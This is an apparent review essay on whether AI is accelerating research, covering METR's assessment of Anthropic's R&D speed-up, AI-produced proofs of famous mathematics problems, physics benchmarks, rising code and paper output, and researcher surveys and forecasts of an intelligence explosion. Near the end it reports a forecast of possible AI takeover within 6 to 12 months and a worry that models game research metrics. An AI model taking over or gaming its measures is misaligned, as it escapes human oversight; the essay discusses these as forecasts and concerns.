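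The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A fixed number of ECI points corresponds roughly to a fixed multiple of computing power and software efficiency combined. If that combination had been growing tenfold a year, doubling the pace of score growth would mean it grew a hundredfold a year.

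Across models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR is very unsure of the share and thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

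Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

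Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

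METR's finding is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research substantially, but it is much weaker evidence that the speed-up can sustain itself, because a pace can double without continuing to rise. Anthropic's spending on computing power has also been growing quickly, so its record can't show whether progress would accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments would be hard to see while the company keeps buying more.

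The acceleration might also come in spurts, because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI finds ways to do the first stage with almost none. Training then needs only about half as much computing power, and this gain might come very quickly, but there are no further gains until someone improves the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new kinds of model. If they are right, progress could accelerate sharply on tasks with checkable answers, including much of mathematics and software, while fields whose results are harder to check continue at closer to their old pace.

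## Fields where machines already match experts

Machines now match or surpass experts at much of the work in board games, mathematics, theoretical physics and programming. People can check the answers in these fields, so a discontinuity should appear there early. Most of these machines did nothing to improve their own design, so their record is weak evidence about whether AI progress would accelerate itself, but better evidence about how much a field advances once it has expert machines.

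### Chess and Go

In chess, passing the best people made no visible difference to the pace of improvement. Programs had gained just under 40 Elo points a year on their way to the world champion's level of 2800, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best programs are now rated about 3,600 on computer rating lists, a gain of roughly 800 points in 29 years, or a little under 30 a year. These ratings aren't exactly comparable with human ones, but they show no sign of a speed-up. For most of that time people wrote every improvement, and playing better chess doesn't help a program write chess programs.

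Machines made a real jump in ability at Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated successive versions of its program AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

| Version | Date | Known for | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beating the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beating Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world | 3,739 |
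| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Winning 60 online games in a row against top professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Learning without any human games | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained about 2,000 rating points in two years, whereas earlier Go programs had needed some 25 years to cover most of the human range. The jump started below the level of the best players, when DeepMind combined deep neural networks with search and a great deal of computing power, so reaching human level didn't cause it.

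AlphaGo Zero also had a feedback loop. It started with random moves and trained on games against itself, so every improvement gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. In one training run it took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so it crossed the entire human range in that time. Its progress then slowed and levelled off far above that range. The version in the table took 40 days to train. The loop improved the player but not the learning algorithm, which stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it.

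People then learned from the machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and new moves became more likely to be good.

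Other changes in how professionals train could explain some of the improvement, but the timing is hard to attribute to coincidence. The data cover only about five years after AlphaGo, too few to distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. A level effect seems more likely, because a person can memorise or imitate only so much of a machine's play. Learning from machines was also unusually easy in Go, because a program can evaluate a move in seconds and a player who adopts a better move wins more games even without knowing why it is better.

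### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery, calls the estimate conservative. DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 35 in 2025. According to the essay, mathematicians generally feel that AI reasoning then went through a "phase transition" within eight or nine months.

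Olympiad problems are exercises with known solutions, whereas the First Proof project tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second batch of ten problems, which four AI systems attempted using models available to the public in May. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

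Solutions to much more famous problems followed in the autumn. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to the estimate from a known formula.

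Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Volunteers certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiles and that its final theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

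On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere under smooth transformations. The counterexamples, known as exotic spheres, are equivalent to it under continuous transformations but not smooth ones. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

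The pace of famous results has jumped. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, and over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one. Solutions to two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, then came out 73 days apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that only a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

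Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very capable AI, so nobody can have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy for machines. This answers the objection that machines could produce a run of impressive results without being good at mathematics in general, by solving whichever of the thousands of open problems happen to suit them.

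It's less clear how much of the work the machine did. According to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert can do with a machine. The 377 results are better evidence of what machines can do alone, though on less famous questions.

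Some of the surge may come from a backlog that can be cleared only once. The Clay list has four problems left. The new proofs also rely heavily on tools that people had already built. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a research programme Morrison helped to develop. That proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper. A number theorist in the Quanta report said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

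If machines are mainly finishing what human mathematicians had prepared, famous results will come quickly for a while and then slow down, which would be a level effect. A growth effect would require machines, or people working with them, to keep producing new tools and questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to new ideas in the Riemann proof, so the machines are probably doing more than combining existing ideas. A few months of results can't show how long such results will keep coming.

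AI has also entered ordinary mathematical research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. That figure measures how widely mathematicians use AI, not how much mathematics it produces. A count of disclosures would treat Tao's essay, which discloses that AI helped with the literature search, the diagrams and the conversion of slides into text, the same as a paper in which AI proved the main theorem. Disclosure has also become more of a duty, since the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, recommends that authors report the tools they use.

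### From proofs to understanding

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they doubt that a rush of solved problems is the kind of progress they care about, because they see solving problems as only a "proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding.

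The proxy used to work because a mathematician who settled a famous question almost always needed a new idea to do it. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, until it reached textbooks and sometimes practical use. Once a machine can settle the question in a way that nobody can follow, a solution no longer guarantees an idea that others can develop. The medallists argue that AI companies, which treat famous problems as benchmarks, are pursuing the proxy at the expense of the goal. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

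The Riemann proof illustrates their worry. Alpöge released no paper that people could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge on losing "a principal guiding light". Unsolved problems help mathematicians decide what to work on, and a solution that nobody understands removes a problem without suggesting what to study next.

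The mathematician Henry Cohn goes further than the medallists. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he writes that an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not fully understood it, and it has had much less influence than a proof of that conjecture should have. Cohn finds today's models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may contain new and important ideas, but reading them carefully can be "an exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming process".

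Cohn's claim is too strong for a proof that a computer has checked. Mathematicians could not safely build on Mochizuki's conclusion because they doubted his proof as well as failing to understand it. They can now build on the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming it was true, and all of these became unconditional when its proof passed the checks, even though nobody understood the proof. These gains in knowledge are real but smaller than they sound, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true and were hoping to learn why.

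Tao breaks the path from an open problem to shared knowledge into five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It enters the standard theory, in its best form, through textbooks and reference works.

AI has sped up the first two stages enormously. Its record on the third is mixed because it often explains trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. Tao thinks authors and their tools can't optimise the fourth on their own, and that the fifth is the slowest and most valuable. He therefore expects proofs to pile up between the stages as they go from scarce to abundant.

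Suppose mathematicians can absorb 100 important results a year, and the supply of new results rises from 100 to 1,000 a year. If better tools let them absorb 150, shared understanding grows only 50% faster, and after five years there is a backlog of 4,250 results. The true gain would be larger if mathematicians could pick out the best 150 results each year, but someone would first have to identify them.

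This delay could be temporary. Tao expects AI to get much better at exposition, and machines are already helping with the work that follows a discovery. Within a day of the exotic-spheres papers, Morrison had published a plan for checking the lasagna proof in Lean and invited other people to put their AI systems to work on it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. His reply to the medallists appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and Nguyen sees no great problem if it takes a "village" of mathematicians to interpret a machine's proof.

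The dispute matters mainly for its effect on later research. If only people can decide which results are worth building on, human reading speed limits the whole field, and a thousandfold increase in proofs might bring only a modest increase in knowledge. If machines can build directly on theorems that no person understands, that limit no longer applies to proofs, though people would know less and less about what had been proved. Tao gives one reason to doubt that machines could do this indefinitely. They learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and reorganising, so a field that stopped doing this work might eventually hold back its machines too.

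### Calculation in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics has had the same rise in machine ability without a comparable run of discoveries. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is easy to check but hard to guess.

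OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access and the ability to run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of about $2.30. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but in each of those cases the experts found a mistake in their own solution. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. Without internet access, both models got 46. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so the models had apparently memorised a lot of that literature. Each system attempted the set only once, so differences of a few problems mean little.

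Older tests support the same conclusion. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that when specialists regraded the leading physics benchmarks, many evaluations were faulty and the best models scored close to the maximum.

Yet Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. The problems in their study help explain why. Most require adapting a known method to a new case. In one, the task is to take a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and find the corresponding result in four dimensions. A physicist who had worked on the original paper needed about a day for it, and other experts might have needed several. Work like this can be novel, and even publishable, but physicists don't regard it as a discovery.

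Concrete calculations come late in physics research. Researchers first have to build a theory, find a good question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. When the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues find current agents poor at changing direction in this way, and say that agents asked for new problems tend to focus on details that people find dull. They offer these as impressions they can't quantify. If they are right, the rest of the work limits the gain from automating calculations, and a theorist who used to spend half their time calculating can become at most twice as productive.

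Mathematics may have moved faster partly because its best-known questions were ready for machines to attempt. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a precise statement, and a computer could check a proof of it. The great questions of physics, such as what dark matter is, don't take this form, and answering them may require data that nobody has. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since OpenAI published its safety report on Astra only in September, a month before *TheoPhysEval* came out, and physicists had little time to build a research programme around Astra.

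Easy calculation may also harm the training of physicists, though the harm would appear only later. Supervisors used to give problems like these to beginners, who learned the methods and got a first original result. Chandra and colleagues think assigning them no longer makes sense unless the student understands that the purpose is to work through the problem. If people are still needed to choose the questions, physicists will have to find another way to train them.

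### More code and more papers

Programming, unlike mathematics, has a rough measure of whether anyone uses the result. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The first gap is roughly the size one would expect if writing code is a minority of the work behind a release. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, and design, testing and review took the rest, then making coding 2.8 times as fast would make the whole job 1.3 times as fast. This is only a consistency check, since the 180% is an upper figure and may not describe the same developers as the 30%. Some of the additional code may also have replaced simpler code that did the same job, or gone into programs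 that nobody meant to release.

Downloads have a different bottleneck, because AI gives users no extra time or reason to install more programs. A new program may take years to find its users, and many of the additional releases may be worth less than the earlier ones. But download counts can miss benefits. Someone who uses AI to write a small program for personal use may save a lot of time without releasing it, and an improvement to a program that people already have may produce no new downloads.

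The number of scientific papers has risen similarly. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier, which is growth of about 41% a year. By Hanson's figures, the number of scientific journals had grown by less than 5% a year since 1750. If papers were a fair measure of knowledge, science would already be growing at a rate unlike anything in its past.

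The server's managers took a different view in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which described a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". From October they limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). One month of data is weak evidence, and co-authors can divide their submissions among themselves. But the need for a cap is a direct example of Tao's mismatch between stages, since AI speeds up writing much more than it speeds up moderation, refereeing or reading.

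Some of the additional papers surely contain knowledge that would otherwise have come later. Nobody can yet say how many, because the usual signs of a paper's value, such as citations and successful replications, take years to accumulate. Citations may also become less reliable now that AI can produce papers that cite one another at almost no cost.

None of this is visible in the economy as a whole. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

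The figure is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed production, but weak evidence about intellectual progress. Software is a small part of the economy. If it made up 2% of output, a 30% productivity gain in software would raise overall productivity by about 0.6%, and only once. Gains from a new technology also take time to appear in productivity statistics, as they did with computers, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never affect those statistics.

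## What researchers and forecasters expect

Because the measurements so far fit both a short burst of AI progress and a lasting acceleration, much of the debate relies on expert predictions. But machines have never taken over all research, so no expert has a track record of predicting what happens when they do. Surveys and forecasts are therefore better evidence of where informed people disagree than of what will happen.

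### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 on how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. They defined human-level AI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a fairly low bar. Respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist one day, and they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years.

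| Group | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People who had attended conferences on general AI supplied 42% of the replies, so their answers heavily influenced the overall figure of 75%. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at about 50%.

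These answers show little sign that respondents expected an intelligence explosion. If the yearly chance of superintelligence stayed constant after human level, a 75% chance within 30 years would imply about 9% within the first two, and the median answer was 10%. Someone who expected human-level machines to improve themselves rapidly would have put much more of the probability in those two years. A minority probably did, since the mean answer for two years was 19%.

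People who thought the whole subject was confused had little reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to measure the bias from non-response. They had also organised or hosted the conferences that two of the surveyed groups came from, and Bostrom was using the results in a book on superintelligence.

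In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They asked 299 of the respondents about a version of Good's argument, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

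Respondents disagreed widely despite that stable median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 12% of respondents gave the argument a more than 80% chance of being right, while 26% gave it 20% or less. The other answers were spread fairly evenly in between.

The question also combines faster technological progress and faster AI progress into one process, so researchers who expected AI to advance much faster than medicine and engineering could not say so. Two other questions in the 2023 survey separate them better. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chances of AI vastly better than people existing within the same periods were 10% and 60%. Different people answered the two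 questions, and "dramatically" is vague, but the results suggest that many researchers expect machines to speed up technology even without a leap to superintelligence.

Another result counts against an explosion driven by extra researchers. Respondents estimated how much halving each of five inputs would have slowed AI progress over the previous decade. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researcher effort and better algorithms least. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have prevented either none of the progress or all of it.

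Small changes in wording also had large effects. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but put the same chance of their being able to take over every *occupation* at 2116. People who were asked in what year the chance would reach 50% put the task milestone 17 years away, while the answers of people who were asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Because wording shifts the answers this much, the difference between a 40% and a 60% estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion means little.

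### Interviews on automating AI research

Multiple-choice surveys reveal little about people's reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

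Most interviewees expected AI to become very good at programming first and then at AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though 16 interviews contained doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

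The most common doubt, raised in 15 interviews, was whether AI would have good research ideas or "taste". These researchers often expected AI to find it harder to think of a good experiment than to run one. Two of them said the hard part was judging ideas, since a model can easily produce thousands. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data.

Company researchers said they had watched progress overturn earlier objections. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have incentives to hold their views, because companies need to impress investors and academics need to satisfy reviewers. Researchers who take the idea seriously also tend to leave universities for the companies, so some of the divide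 comes from people choosing workplaces that suit their views.

The sample probably overstates how seriously AI researchers take the idea, because Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, related workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of an intelligence explosion may also have hidden some disagreement. They described each generation of AI arriving faster than the last but called the result "exponential growth", which requires only a constant growth rate.

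The interviews also suggest how AI capability could advance faster than the world's intellectual progress. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep the AI systems that are best at research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time, and a public release would help competitors. If companies kept these systems to themselves, scientists in other fields would have to work with weaker ones. One company researcher disagreed, arguing that AI companies know so little about other fields that they would gain more by selling access to people who know those fields well.

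### The record of dated forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI have been wrong in both directions. I. J. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. It did not appear before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Vinge also counted people working closely with computers as a possible route, so if a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a generous reading of his forecast might count the two together as greater-than-human intelligence.

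In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) recalls Vinge's forecast as a prediction of the Singularity itself, but Vinge's dates apply to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He expected that to transform the world within days or months. If superhuman machines arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the date, but that alone won't show that he was right about how quickly the world would change afterward.

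Other experts have been too cautious. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 participants said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, within 27 years, but AI did so in three. By December 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader version of the Riemann Hypothesis, among AI's recent results.

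A forecast of an even chance within 27 years allows for some chance within three, and this task was only one of 39 in the survey. But it was one of the few that directly concerned new knowledge, and researchers had expected it to take longer than any other. Their error is a good reason to distrust long timelines for the remaining kinds of research. It isn't evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating once machines do that research.

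### Changes of mind in late 2026

Opinion has moved quickly. In 2025, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

Patel was impressed by data from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he argues mainly from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new theories. That weakness matters to mathematicians, but AI companies mostly want methods that improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Patel therefore thinks a machine that is good only at well-defined problems would be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He also expects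 machines to find ideas that people have overlooked. For example, a friend who works in AI has argued to him that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

This is a good argument that AI can soon automate much of AI research, but a weaker one that progress will then keep accelerating for a long time, because the overlooked ideas may be another backlog that machines can clear only once.

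Critics questioned whether AI research is as easy to check as Patel assumes. One objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements often spread beyond the task that inspired them, as the transformer spread beyond translation.

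Patel also concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6 can solve a million-dollar mathematics problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated AI research to fix this by making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years and an enormous increase in computing power, so repeating it in a year would require better software to provide much of the improvement that previously came from new chips.

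*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil is doubtful because AI would have to improve its own software by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and he finds the evidence for this too thin. His median date for full automation is 2040.

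Erdil still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan. They disagree mainly about the returns on software research, and uncertainty about those returns also left Tadepalli's simulations almost evenly split.

Several other forecasters shortened their timelines in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had proposed the test for a slow takeoff, now sees AI on course for very rapid progress and a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months. These changes of mind are not independent evidence, because many followed METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasters read and interview one another. A flaw in that assessment could mislead all of them.

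### AI capability or effects on the world

Arguments about a single forecast are often about different parts of it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the writer Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon speed up AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the first two, which concern AI capability.

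In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mainly dispute the third. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

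They also doubt that AI research is as close to automation as Patel thinks. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. Kapoor and colleagues think most tests overstate progress because they use tasks with easily checked answers. This part of the dispute is about what AI can do, and further tests could settle much of it.

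Kapoor and colleagues have an interest in the answer, since they made their case while announcing a new research organisation devoted to AI's bottlenecks. But people with different interests accept much of what they say about the world. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warn that an intelligence explosion is possible, yet concede that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology. They note that running experiments, getting specialised materials and meeting regulations would still take time.

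*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, compares explaining AI's effects by intelligence alone to explaining the Industrial Revolution by horsepower alone. Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

Patel could therefore be right about AI research while Kapoor and colleagues are right about medicine, where new drugs must still go through clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could shorten those trials by replacing some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. How much faster medicine advances would then depend partly on reforms that better AI can't make by itself.
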